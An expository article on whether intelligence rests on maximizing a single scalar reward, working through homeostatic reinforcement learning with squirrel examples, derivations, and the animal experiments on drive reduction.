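# What homeostatic and multi-drive models of animal motivation show about scalar reward

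## The dispute over whether intelligence rests on maximizing one quantity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. In its standard form the reward is scalar, meaning the agent receives a single number at each step. Animals seem to work differently. A squirrel has to eat, drink, keep warm and avoid hawks, and eating does not relieve its thirst. Since 2021, two groups of researchers have disagreed in print about what this difference implies. One group holds that pursuing a single reward can account for intelligence in both animals and machines, while the other holds that animals' many needs are evidence against that view.

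### Agents, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning theory divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent has to deal with. An animal's environment can include its own body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, treats the body's internal dynamics as part of the environment. At each step, the agent observes the current situation, or state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

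A good policy earns a large total over the long run, even at the cost of a small reward now. Most models shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If R(t) is the reward at step t, the agent tries to maximize the expected value of

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + γ³R(3) + …

Suppose a well-fed squirrel gets a reward of 1 from eating a nut today, or 10 from burying it and eating it in winter, 100 days later. If each step is one day and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the buried nut is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ today, or about 3.7, so the squirrel does better to bury it. With γ = 0.9, the buried nut is worth less than 0.001, so the squirrel should eat it today. The value of a state or an action is the expected total of discounted future reward, so burying a nut can have a high value even though it brings no reward that day.

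A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. If a squirrel's trip across an open lawn for an acorn scores +3 for food and −2 for safety, the vector reward is (3, −2). A scalar reward needs a rule that turns the pair into one number, a step called scalarization. Adding the two scores gives +1, so the trip is worth making, but counting safety double gives −1, so the squirrel should stay in its tree. Scalarization also loses information, because an agent that receives only the +1 cannot tell a dangerous trip for a large acorn from a safe trip for a small one.

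### Homeostasis and drives

Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps bodily variables such as temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits. The target level for each variable is its setpoint. Modellers use "drive" to mean a measure of how far the body is from its setpoints, but in ordinary usage the word also means the motive for one need, such as hunger.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined these ideas with reinforcement learning by defining primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil bodily needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes the body in their model as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, and drive as the distance from that point to the setpoint. This distance is a single number however many dimensions the space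 has. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find some support in homeostatic models, which combine several needs into a single reward.

### The claim that reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that abilities such as perception and memory serve to earn an agent more reward. All four are prominent reinforcement learning researchers and wrote the paper at the AI company DeepMind.

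The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To keep hunger low over its lifetime, the squirrel needs perception to pick out good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to store them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would also need many abilities to pursue one goal, since it would have to recognize dirty utensils, handle them, and persuade small children to make less mess.

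Silver and colleagues see an advantage in explaining abilities as ways to maximize reward. Such an explanation can say that an animal tells crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, whereas studying perception as its own problem only describes how the animal does it. This advantage is real, but it comes from tying abilities to a purpose, and an account with three or four purposes would provide much of it too.

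Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this claim, which concerns whether reward can express goals, from the newer claim that the abilities involved in intelligence serve reward. Someone could accept that reward can express every goal and still doubt that the pursuit of reward explains language. The two claims do support each other, however. If intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, and if reward can express every goal, then a complete solution to reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

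The 2021 paper treats reward as scalar, as its critics showed by quoting it, although the wording of its hypothesis leaves this open. Silver and his co-authors define a reward as a scalar observation and write that such a signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regard methods that keep objectives separate as solutions to special cases.

### The reply from multi-objective researchers

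Those critics, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), include several researchers who work on reinforcement learning with vector rewards. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, they agree that scalar reward can give rise to knowledge, learning, imitation and at least a basic use of language. They also accept that evolution optimizes for one thing, reproductive fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes.

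They object that the organisms evolution built have several objectives at every level of analysis, and they count at least five such levels in humans. An animal seeks food, water, social contact and sex without having worked out that these serve reproduction. Reproduction results when the animal satisfies these objectives, and the animal need not represent it as a goal. Even one nutrient can involve several signals. Salt, for example, affects taste receptors, signals that accompany swallowing and digestion, and detectors of the blood's concentration.

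Vamplew and colleagues add that a weighted sum can fail to pick a balanced option, whatever the weights. Suppose a squirrel has three possible ways of life. The first yields 10 units of food and 0 of safety, the second 0 of food and 10 of safety, and the third 4 of each. For any positive weights that add up to 1, at least one of the two extremes scores 5 or more, while the balanced life scores 4. No weighted sum will therefore pick the balanced life, though it may be the only one of the three that a squirrel survives. This is a sound objection to weighted sums but a weaker one to scalar reward in general, because a different rule, such as scoring each life by the lower of its two totals, also yields one number and picks the balanced life.

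The biological argument made by Vamplew and colleagues has a similar gap. They conclude that no single reward signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. But a reward can depend on the state of the body. It can include a large immediate penalty for a wound and a penalty for an empty stomach that starts small and grows each hour, and the sum of the two is still one number. A reward that depends on the body's state can also account for their observation that food is worth more to a hungry animal. Their examples do rule out a fixed exchange rate between food, water and safety that ignores the animal's condition, but few defenders of scalar reward would want one.

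The two sides are also closer on decision-making than their titles suggest. Three of the twelve authors wrote a shorter piece for readers concerned with AI safety, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. There they recall that Sutton, after hearing them present their work in 2015, told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Yet they acknowledge that the agents they favour turn vectors into scalars as well. Such an agent does so internally, after it has received the separate numbers, whereas a conventional agent gets a reward that someone has already combined. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where the combining takes place and what the agent can learn before it happens. (Their case that a single reward would be unsafe for advanced AI is a separate matter of design.)

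### Four questions in one

"Does an animal maximize one quantity?" can mean at least four things, and both sides move between them.

1. **Description.** Can an observer describe the animal's behaviour as maximizing one quantity?
2. **Computation.** Does the animal's brain compute one quantity, on which it compares all its options?
3. **Learning.** Does the brain learn from one signal?
4. **Selection.** Did evolution select for one quantity?

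An animal's consistent choices do not guarantee that its nervous system contains a single scale for comparing options, although it is reasonable to look for one. *Representations of Value in the Brain* lays out a common way of moving from a description of choices to a claim about the computation behind them. In economic models, an animal is assumed to compare options on a single scale, which its choices reveal. Since neural systems produce those choices, one would expect to find the scale somewhere in the nervous system.

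Three imaginary squirrels all cross the lawn for an acorn when hungry and stay in the tree when a hawk is about, but their brains work differently. In the first, one circuit adds up hunger, thirst and danger for each option and picks the option with the best total, and a single signal derived from that total trains the whole brain. In the second, a feeding circuit learns from food and an escape circuit learns from frights, each through its own signal, and a common stage weighs their estimates on one scale. The third has the same two circuits and separate signals but no common stage. Instead, fright shuts feeding off.

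An observer who records only these choices can write down one reward function that fits all three squirrels, so all three can be described as maximizing one quantity. Only the first two compute their choices by maximizing one quantity, and only the first learns that way. If all three leave equally many descendants, natural selection does not favor any of these brains over the others.

Selection is the easiest of the four to confuse with the rest, because the evolutionary function of a behavior can sound like the animal's own goal. An infertile squirrel would still hoard nuts in autumn, even though hoarding could not help it have offspring. It pursues food and safety because animals that pursued them used to leave more young. So although fitness is one quantity, the brain need not maximize one, and a squirrel's several drives do not count against a single quantity in evolution. If anything,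 evolution suggests that a process that optimizes one quantity can produce animals that pursue several. Silver and colleagues do not need reward to match fitness either, since the reward in their main example is satiation.

### Why description is the easiest question to win

The 2021 hypothesis concerns what intelligence "can be understood as" doing. Read literally, that is a claim about description, and any behaviour can be described as maximizing reward. For example, if we assign a reward of 1 to each action in a record of a squirrel's behaviour, and 0 to anything else it could have done in the same situation, the squirrel maximizes reward perfectly, but we have learned nothing about why it behaves as it does.

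Bowling and colleagues give a more serious version of this point. They represent a goal as a set of preferences among histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles over histories. They then impose the four standard axioms of rational choice:

- the agent can compare any two options;
- its preferences do not run in a circle;
- mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not change the preference;
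- between a better and a worse option there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given option in the middle.

Under these axioms there is a number u(h), the utility of each history h, that captures all the preferences. One can then define the reward for a new step t as the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up over a lifetime to the utility of the whole life, apart from a constant. The reward hypothesis then holds almost by definition. But such a reward may depend on the agent's entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the preferences must meet a fifth condition for the reward to depend only on the latest step. This condition governs how much a difference between two futures still matters when a given step comes before them.

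So scalar reward may be unable to describe some goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress that the first axiom already excludes goals whose parts nobody can compare, and they give happiness and justice as a possible case. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, whether the older hypothesis is true likewise depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". A squirrel that preferred acorns to hazelnuts, hazelnuts to beechnuts and beechnuts to acorns would break the second axiom. A defender of scalar reward could still reply that the squirrel was a little hungrier at the third choice and so in a different state.

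A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim of Silver and his co-authors "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and complained that they support it by pointing to solutions that are consistent with it. This is too harsh on the paper as a research programme, since engineers can build what it proposes and see whether it works, but it is a fair criticism of the paper's claim about animals. The squirrel's reward is satiation in one passage, and elsewhere it may be survival time, reproductive success or the avoidance of pain. As long as the reward can be any of these, hardly any behaviour could count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis becomes testable once a researcher fixes the reward in advance, for instance from measurements of the animal's body, and uses it to predict choices not yet observed.

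## How to turn several bodily needs into one reward

A researcher who wants to set an animal's reward in advance from measurements of its body needs a rule that turns hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. Keramati and Gutkin published the best-known rule in 2011, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*. It formalizes the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 proposal that animals learn to do whatever reduces a drive. They defined reward as the reduction in drive and passed it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers call the combination homeostatic reinforcement learning, or HRRL.

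### The bodily state, the drive and the reward

For a squirrel with only two needs, energy and water, the bodily state H is a point on a plane, and the setpoint H* is the point where the squirrel would like to be. In the examples below, "a hunger of 4" means that energy is 4 units below its setpoint, and thirst is measured the same way for water.

The drive, which measures how far H is from H*, is

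D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

with one term in the sum for each need. Here h₁ might be the squirrel's current energy level and h₁* the ideal one. The exponent n sets how steeply a need gains weight as it grows. The root m then compresses the total. If n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, known as Euclidean distance. If both are 1, D simply adds up the deviations.

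Published versions of this formula differ in small ways. The 2014 paper by Keramati and Gutkin mistakenly calls the case m = n = 1 Euclidean; the 2011 paper gives the correct value of 2. A recent review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), prints m as the inner exponent and 1/r as the outer one, although its text calls the parameters m and n. When moving between the papers, it helps to check which letter is inside the sum.

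An outcome such as a meal changes the bodily state by some amount K, and its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4 and m = 2, a squirrel with a hunger of 4 and no thirst has a drive of √(4⁴) = 16. A meal that cuts its hunger to 2 lowers the drive to √(2⁴) = 4, so the reward is 12. If a cold night then raises its hunger back to 4, the reward is −12.

Digestion can take hours, which is too long for an animal to connect a meal with what it did to get it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the animal estimates K from taste and smell and receives the reward at once. A standard learning algorithm then compares this reward with the one it predicted and adjusts its estimates, with no special machinery for hunger or thirst. Later work has kept the definition of reward almost unchanged. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), for instance,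 multiplies the difference in drive by a positive constant, which rescales every reward without changing which policy is best.

### Why maximizing this reward keeps the body stable

A squirrel cannot increase its total reward by starving itself before each meal. Food is more rewarding to a starving squirrel, but the squirrel loses reward as it gets hungrier, and this loss offsets the extra reward from eating.

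To see this, write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted total of all rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ appears once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ appears with −γ and with γ², which leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting all the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

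The agent cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with. If γ is below 1, then 1 − γ is positive, so the agent can raise the total only by lowering the sum in brackets, which is the discounted sum of all later drives. The policy that collects the most reward is therefore also the one that keeps the body closest to its setpoint over time.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and two squirrels both start with a drive of 10. The first eats steadily, and its drive falls to 6, then 3, then 0. The second fasts first, so its drive climbs to 14 before a feast brings it down to 3 and then another meal brings it to 0. The feast brings a reward of 11, more than any meal the first squirrel eats. But the fast came earlier and brought a reward of −4, so the second squirrel's discounted total is 8.33, compared with 9.13 for the first.

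Keramati and Gutkin prove the result for paths that end at the setpoint, which is a stronger assumption than they need. If the drive has an upper limit and the agent never stops, the formula above holds unchanged. If the path stops at step T with the drive at D_T, the total has one more term, −γ^(T−1)D_T, which equals the total penalty for staying at D_T forever. This is useful because a squirrel that starves to death is scored as if it had gone on starving. If the designer instead penalized the squirrel by its current drive at every step, death would end the penalties, and the squirrel might score better by dying than by continuing to starve.

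The theorem also depends on how reward is defined. A referee of the 2014 paper pointed out, in a report the journal published, that the proof holds only within the theory, because Keramati and Gutkin had defined reward as a move toward the setpoint. They accepted this and added "Within this framework" to their abstract. The theorem establishes that an agent with this reward will regulate its body, but experiments are needed to find out whether animals have this reward.

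### What discounting does

If γ is 1, the factor (1 − γ) is zero, so the drives between the first and last states don't affect the total. The total is then D₀ − D_T, which is 10 for both the steady eater and the one that fasts.

The 2014 paper illustrates this with a hill walk from a drop-off point to a pick-up point, where height stands for drive. If the walker gives all moments equal weight, the summed changes in height depend only on those two points. According to the paper, the same is true of the summed height, but that depends on the route, since an hour in the valley adds less than an hour on the ridge.

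Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals discount the future because they have to in order to stay stable. A referee called the argument "bizarre" because it depends on an animal being able to heat its body to 45°C and then cool down again, when an animal that hot would die. The formula supports the referee's objection. A path that ends in death has a large D_T, so even an agent that does not discount will avoid it. Such an agent only fails to avoid deviations that it survives, such as a long illness followed by full recovery.

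Even this failure comes from rewarding *changes* in drive. An agent penalized for its drive at each step of a finite life would prefer a short illness to a long one even without discounting. So the need for discounting comes from this particular reward, not from homeostasis in general. In their reply to the referees, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation for discounting. Uncertainty about the future is another explanation.

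Because the path matters when γ is below 1, the model can produce behaviour that anticipates a need. The 2011 paper considers an animal that receives a signal of coming cold. Suppose the cold will lower its temperature by 2 degrees one step later, after which its temperature returns to normal, and the drive is the square of the deviation. If the animal waits, its drive is 0 and then 4. If it shivers at the signal and warms itself by 1 degree, it is 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, so its drive is 1 at each step, for a total of 2 instead of 4. For γ just below 1, the best amount of early warming is just under half of the expected drop.

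This is a form of allostasis, but the setpoint never moves, and the animal shivers early only because it has learned what follows the signal. The result depends on how the drive grows with deviation from the setpoint. If the drive were equal to the deviation, early warming would replace deviations of 0 and 2 with 1 and 1. The total would be the same, and an animal that discounts the future would wait for the cold before shivering.

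### The link to reward shaping

Engineers who train artificial agents often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The agent may then pursue the extra rewards and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same whatever potentials the designer picks.

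If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping reward is D(old) − γD(new), which is nearly the homeostatic reward. The exact relation is

D(old) − D(new) = [D(old) − γD(new)] − (1 − γ)D(new)

The part in square brackets is pure shaping, so it does not affect which policy is best. The best policy depends only on the remaining term, a small penalty at each step proportional to the current drive. This gives a second proof of the equivalence theorem, without a telescoping sum. The theorem fails at γ = 1 because the penalty vanishes and only shaping is left.

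The bracketed part still helps the agent learn. If a hungry agent receives only the penalty, its reward after a meal is still negative, though slightly less so than before. With the full homeostatic reward, it gets a positive reward as soon as it eats. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several homeostatic rewards in simulated agents and found that the difference in drive worked best (*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, 2021).

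Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environments. Keramati and Gutkin use such an extra reward in their account of overeating, where very tasty food brings a fixed bonus T on top of the reduction in drive. Suppose hunger is the only need, the drive is hunger squared, and each nut supplies 1 unit of energy. Without a bonus, the squirrel stops eating at its setpoint, because one more nut would bring a reward of −1. With a bonus of 2, that nut brings a reward of 1, so the squirrel stops one unit past its setpoint, and to an observer it would look like a squirrel with a higher setpoint.

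### How one need changes the value of another

The table shows the effect of the same meal, which cuts hunger from 4 to 2, when the squirrel is also thirsty. The value of n is still 4. The two sums are the totals inside the brackets of the drive formula, before the root.

| Thirst | Sum before the meal | Sum after the meal | Reward with m = 2 | Reward with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 16 | √256 − √16 = 12 | 240 |
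| 3 | 337 | 97 | √337 − √97 ≈ 8.5 | 240 |
| 6 | 1,552 | 1,312 | √1,552 − √1,312 ≈ 3.2 | 240 |

The meal always takes 240 off the sum. With m = 1 there is no root, so thirst doesn't change the meal's reward. With m = 2 the square root rises more slowly as the sum grows, so the same 240 produces a smaller reward when the squirrel is thirstier. On the map, a squirrel that is far from its setpoint in the thirst direction does not get much closer by taking a few steps in the food direction.

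The general result takes one derivative. Let S be the sum before the meal and S′ the sum after it, so that the reward is S^(1/m) − S′^(1/m). Let x be the thirst, which adds xⁿ to both sums. Then

∂r/∂x = (n/m) · xⁿ⁻¹ · [S^(1/m − 1) − S′^(1/m − 1)]

S is larger than S′ because the meal reduced hunger. If m is greater than 1, the exponent 1/m − 1 is negative, so raising the larger sum to this exponent gives the smaller result. The bracket is therefore negative, and the meal becomes less rewarding as thirst grows. If m is 1, the bracket is zero, and thirst doesn't change the meal's reward. If m were below 1, thirst would make food more rewarding.

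Equation 8 of the 2014 paper has the wrong sign, greater than zero, although the sentence before it correctly describes an inhibiting effect. The 2011 paper and the 2025 review both have less than zero. Keramati and Gutkin wanted the inhibition because animals show it. In experiments they cite, thirst weakens an animal's responses for food, and hunger weakens its responses for water.

The value of m has no effect on a choice between immediate and certain outcomes, so this interaction does not explain why a thirsty squirrel drinks before it eats. Suppose the squirrel in the last row, with a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 6, can choose between 2 units of food and 2 units of water. With m = 2, the water is worth about 16.8 and the food about 3.2. With m = 1, where the needs do not interact, the water is worth 1,040 and the food 240. The squirrel drinks in both cases, because taking a root never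 changes which of two sums is smaller.

The root matters when outcomes are uncertain or spread over time. It also matters when the squirrel has to decide how hard to work for a meal, if work carries a separate penalty. An experimenter who records only which bowl a thirsty animal goes to first will learn nothing about m.

The value of m also affects how a brain could compute the reward. When m = 1, the total reward is the sum of a separate reward for each need, so a feeding circuit could compute its share without information about water. When m is above 1, the reward for a meal also depends on how thirsty the animal is, so any circuit that computes it needs that information.

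### Dose, deprivation and risk

When hunger is the only need, the same formula with n = 4 and m = 2 makes the drive equal to hunger squared. For a squirrel with a hunger of 4, meals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units are worth 7, 12, 15 and 16, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Past the setpoint, the value falls. A meal of 6 units is worth 12, the same as a meal of 2, and a meal of more than 8 units has a negative reward.

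Simpler models multiply the size of a meal by the animal's level of deprivation, so the meal's value rises in proportion to its size. Keramati and Gutkin show that this product is a linear approximation to their drive-reduction reward and is accurate for small meals. Experiments with large meals can distinguish the two, because only the drive-reduction formula predicts that value will rise and then fall as meal size increases.

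The same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Two units of food give a reward of 4 when hunger is 2, 12 when it is 4, and 20 when it is 6.

The squirrel also dislikes risk. Suppose its hunger is 4, and it can either take 2 units of food for certain or toss a coin for 4 units or nothing. Both options supply 2 units on average, but the certain meal gives a reward of 12, while the coin toss gives 16 or 0, an average of 8. The squirrel therefore takes the certain meal.

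The effects of deprivation and risk have one cause, which is that the drive gets steeper as hunger grows. A steeper drive makes the same meal worth more to a hungrier animal. It also means that the first mouthful of a meal, taken when hunger is greatest, is worth more than the last, and this is what makes a certain medium meal better than a gamble on a large one. For a single need the drive is hunger to the power n/m, which gets steeper only if n is greater than m. With several needs, the change in steepness has the same sign as

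(n/m − 1)xⁿ + (n − 1)C

where x is the deviation of the need in question and C is the sum of the terms for all the others. The condition n > m > 1, which the 2014 paper gives, makes this positive in every case, and it covers the inhibition between needs as well.

The 2011 paper reverses the order, giving the condition as m > n > 2. Under its own formula, that would make animals value food less the hungrier they are. With n = 3 and m = 6, for example, 2 units of food would be worth 0.59 at a hunger of 4 and only 0.35 at a hunger of 9. The 2025 review also gives m > n, but it puts m inside the sum, so its condition is correct if the stray r is a misprint for n.

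Losses count for more than equal gains in this model. For the squirrel with a hunger of 4, losing 2 units of energy gives a reward of −20, while gaining 2 gives only 12. The 2025 review describes this as agreement with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. The agreement is only partial, because people often gamble to escape a certain loss and the squirrel would not. Its reward is −20 for a certain loss of 2 units, but averages −24 for a coin toss between losing 4 and losing nothing. The 2014 paper acknowledges that the model does not capture this difference between gains and losses, and suggests that a more general drive function might.

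### A body that changes by itself

In the original model, the body's internal state changes only when the agent acts, so a squirrel that reached its setpoint could lie in its nest forever without needing anything. The discount factor also counts actions and ignores how much time passes between them. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) fixes both problems. It makes time continuous and lets the body's state drift even when the agent does nothing, so resources run down and the agent has to keep replacing them.

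The reward at each moment is now the rate at which the drive is falling, −dD/dt. Integration by parts plays the role of the telescoping sum and gives

V = D(now) + ln(γ) × J

where V is the value of the current state and J is the discounted total of all future drive. For γ between 0 and 1 the logarithm is negative, so the policy with the highest value is again the one with the least deviation. The two versions agree closely for patient agents: at γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the future drives is 0.01 in the step-by-step model and about 0.01005 in the continuous one. The proof requires that bodily variables stay within limits. Laurencon and colleagues justify this by noting that a variable that strays too far either sets off an automatic correction or kills the agent.

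They use the Euclidean drive to work out how needs interact on both sides of the setpoint. When the agent is below its setpoint for food, thirst reduces the reward of eating, as in the table. Above the setpoint, eating is punished, and thirst reduces the punishment too. A large unmet need therefore makes the agent less sensitive to the rewards and punishments tied to its other needs. A later version of the model, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), has the same result.

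When the body drifts, the agent can no longer bring its drive to zero and keep it there. It should instead keep its deviations small and, if the drive gets steeper as they grow, even over time. If the drive is hunger squared, two hours at a hunger of 1 give a total drive of 2, while one hour at 0 and one at 2 give a total of 4. So if trips to the food store have no downside, the squirrel should eat small amounts often.

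### A changing exchange rate between needs

Vamplew and colleagues accept that the brain may compare food, water and other goods in a common currency. But they argue that the "exchange rate" between that currency and the various needs changes with context, and that this limits any account with a single objective.

The drive formula predicts such changes. For small amounts, one unit of food is worth (hunger/thirst)ⁿ⁻¹ units of water, so the rate is fixed only when n = 1. With n = 4, a squirrel with a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 2 should trade water for food at a rate of up to 8 to 1. If its hunger is 2 and its thirst is 4, the rate is one eighth. The rate changes because the squirrel's body has changed, while the rule for calculating reward stays the same.

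This answer works only if the agent knows the state of its body. If it learned only about places, it would find that the same oak tree gave a reward of 12 on one visit and 3.2 on the next, with no way to predict which. Keramati and Gutkin therefore define the agent's state as its surroundings together with its bodily state H. The agent can then learn separately how rewarding the oak tree is when the agent is hungry and when it is thirsty, so the objection no longer applies.

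The first drawback of this approach is that the designer has to choose the setpoints and exponents. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey of the field, notes that designers can pick any measure of distance. A referee of the 2014 paper complained that such arbitrary parameters undermine its claim about what an animal *ought* to do.

The formula adds degrees of temperature to quantities of water, so the choice of units affects how much each need counts. If a designer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, every temperature deviation grows by a factor of 1.8, and with n = 4 its term in the sum grows by a factor of about 10.5. The agent would then give far more weight to temperature. The formula makes the exchange rate between needs vary with the state of the body, but the designer still has to set its overall level for each pair of needs.

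Keramati and Gutkin suggest making these choices less arbitrary by equating the drive with the "surprise" of a bodily state. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability of finding a member of the species in that state, once the species has evolved to occupy a stable range of states. Rare states would then have a high drive. If researchers could measure those probabilities, they could derive the setpoints, exponents and units from them. This is still a proposal, and modellers currently choose these values by hand or fit them to behaviour.

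Adding the body to the agent's state also multiplies the number of situations it has to learn about. A squirrel that knows 100 places and can distinguish 10 levels of hunger and 10 of thirst has 10,000 combinations to learn about. With five needs instead of two, it has 10 million. The 2011 paper acknowledges that this growth "makes learning rather impossible in practice" unless the agent can generalize from one combination to others. Laurencon and colleagues use neural networks, which have some ability to generalize, but they too warn that their algorithm has difficulty settling on a policy when there are many internal variables.

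Some shortcuts avoid the larger state space but can lead to poor choices. The 2017 survey describes agents that store separate action values for each need and consult only those for the most pressing one. Such an agent will walk past water on its way to food, even if it is nearly as thirsty as it is hungry. Keramati and Gutkin suggest another shortcut for habits. When an animal's body changes, it multiplies all its stored values by the ratio of its new drive to its old one. This makes a hungry animal more vigorous in general. But every value changes by the same factor, so a squirrel trained when thirsty would still prefer water after it had drunk its fill and become hungry.

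Both sides of the dispute can accurately describe homeostatic reinforcement learning in their own terms. A defender of scalar reward can point out that the learner maximizes one number and that the rest of the algorithm is standard. Vamplew and colleagues would call that number a single signal hard-coded to achieve several objectives, and the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues uses the phrase "drive-based multi-objective learning and control". Although the reward doesn't represent the needs separately, the bodily state does, so an agent that observes that state can still tell a meal that relieved its hunger from a drink that relieved its thirst, even when both brought exactly the same reward.

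## How to check whether animals are rewarded by meeting needs

From the 1940s onward, psychologists used rats to test whether a fall in drive is rewarding, and by the end of the 1970s most had given up the idea. Homeostatic reinforcement learning revives it but makes the reward depend on the relief an animal expects from an outcome, before that relief arrives.

### Hull's theory and the experiments that damaged it

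Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) left unclear what had to fall for a response to become stronger. Gondra (2006) shows this from Hull's notebooks and the book itself in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*. One chapter begins with the need, such as a shortage of food, and ends by preferring the sensation that comes with it, such as hunger pangs. The formal postulate later in the book returns to the need. Part of the problem was that digestion is slow, so eating doesn't reduce the need immediately. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, Hull switched again, to a drop in "the receptor discharge characteristic of a need".

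Saccharin tests Hull's theory that animals are rewarded by meeting needs, because it tastes sweet but has no calories and passes through the body unchanged. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats preferred it to water and learned to run a maze for it. The rats kept responding, which is evidence against a reply Hull's followers could make, that sweetness had become rewarding through earlier pairings with calories. A reward learned that way should fade once the calories stop coming.

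In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their own brains, although the current had no taste and met no bodily need. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes further evidence against Hull's theory from experiments in the 1960s. When experimenters switched on the same kind of electrode themselves, rats began to eat, drink or mate. If reward is a fall in drive, a current that makes a rat eat should be punishing, yet rats worked to get it.

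Other researchers did the opposite of the saccharin experiments by putting food straight into the stomach, so that it met a need without being tasted. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they received milk this way, but ran to one where they could drink it. In another experiment that Berridge describes, rats pressing a bar for stomach infusions earned only about 30% of their normal calories. In a third, rats would not press for stomach infusions alone or for saccharin alone, but they learned to press for the two together. Meeting a need therefore seems to be a weak reward without taste.

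### Estimating relief from taste

Keramati and Gutkin explain these results by calculating reward from the animal's estimate by taste and smell, written K̂ ("K-hat"), in place of the true effect K:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

In this model, reward depends on the effect an animal expects from a food's taste, but its hunger changes by the food's actual effect, K. Suppose a rat has a hunger of 4, its drive is hunger squared, and reward is the expected fall in drive. A saccharin drink that tastes like 2 units of food brings a reward of 16 − 4 = 12 but leaves the rat just as hungry. Two units of food pumped into the stomach bring no reward, since the rat tastes nothing, but cut its hunger to 2. A normal meal of 2 units would then bring a reward of only 4 − 0 = 4.

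David McFarland separated the two effects in a 1969 experiment with thirsty birds. The birds first learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a tube into the stomach in the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. Birds that got water by mouth pecked the yellow key more and more, then less and less, while those that got it by tube never took up pecking the yellow key.

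In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, pecking for water delivered by mouth rises as the agent learns what the yellow key does, then falls as the agent stops being thirsty. A standard reinforcement learning model explains only the rise, and a simple thermostat-like model explains only the fall. The simulated group given water by tube also ignores the yellow key, but this result doesn't test the theory, because the modellers set K̂ to zero for water the bird could not taste.

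McFarland's other result is better evidence for separating K from K̂. When he varied how much of the water the birds received by mouth and how much by tube, they stopped after the same total. The model gives this result because thirst depends on the water that actually arrives. It also predicts that birds receiving more of their water by mouth will peck faster and so reach that total sooner, which the paper lists as untested. Food seems to follow a different rule. Berridge describes dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein but kept eating their usual amounts and became obese, although the model implies that their meals should have become punishing.

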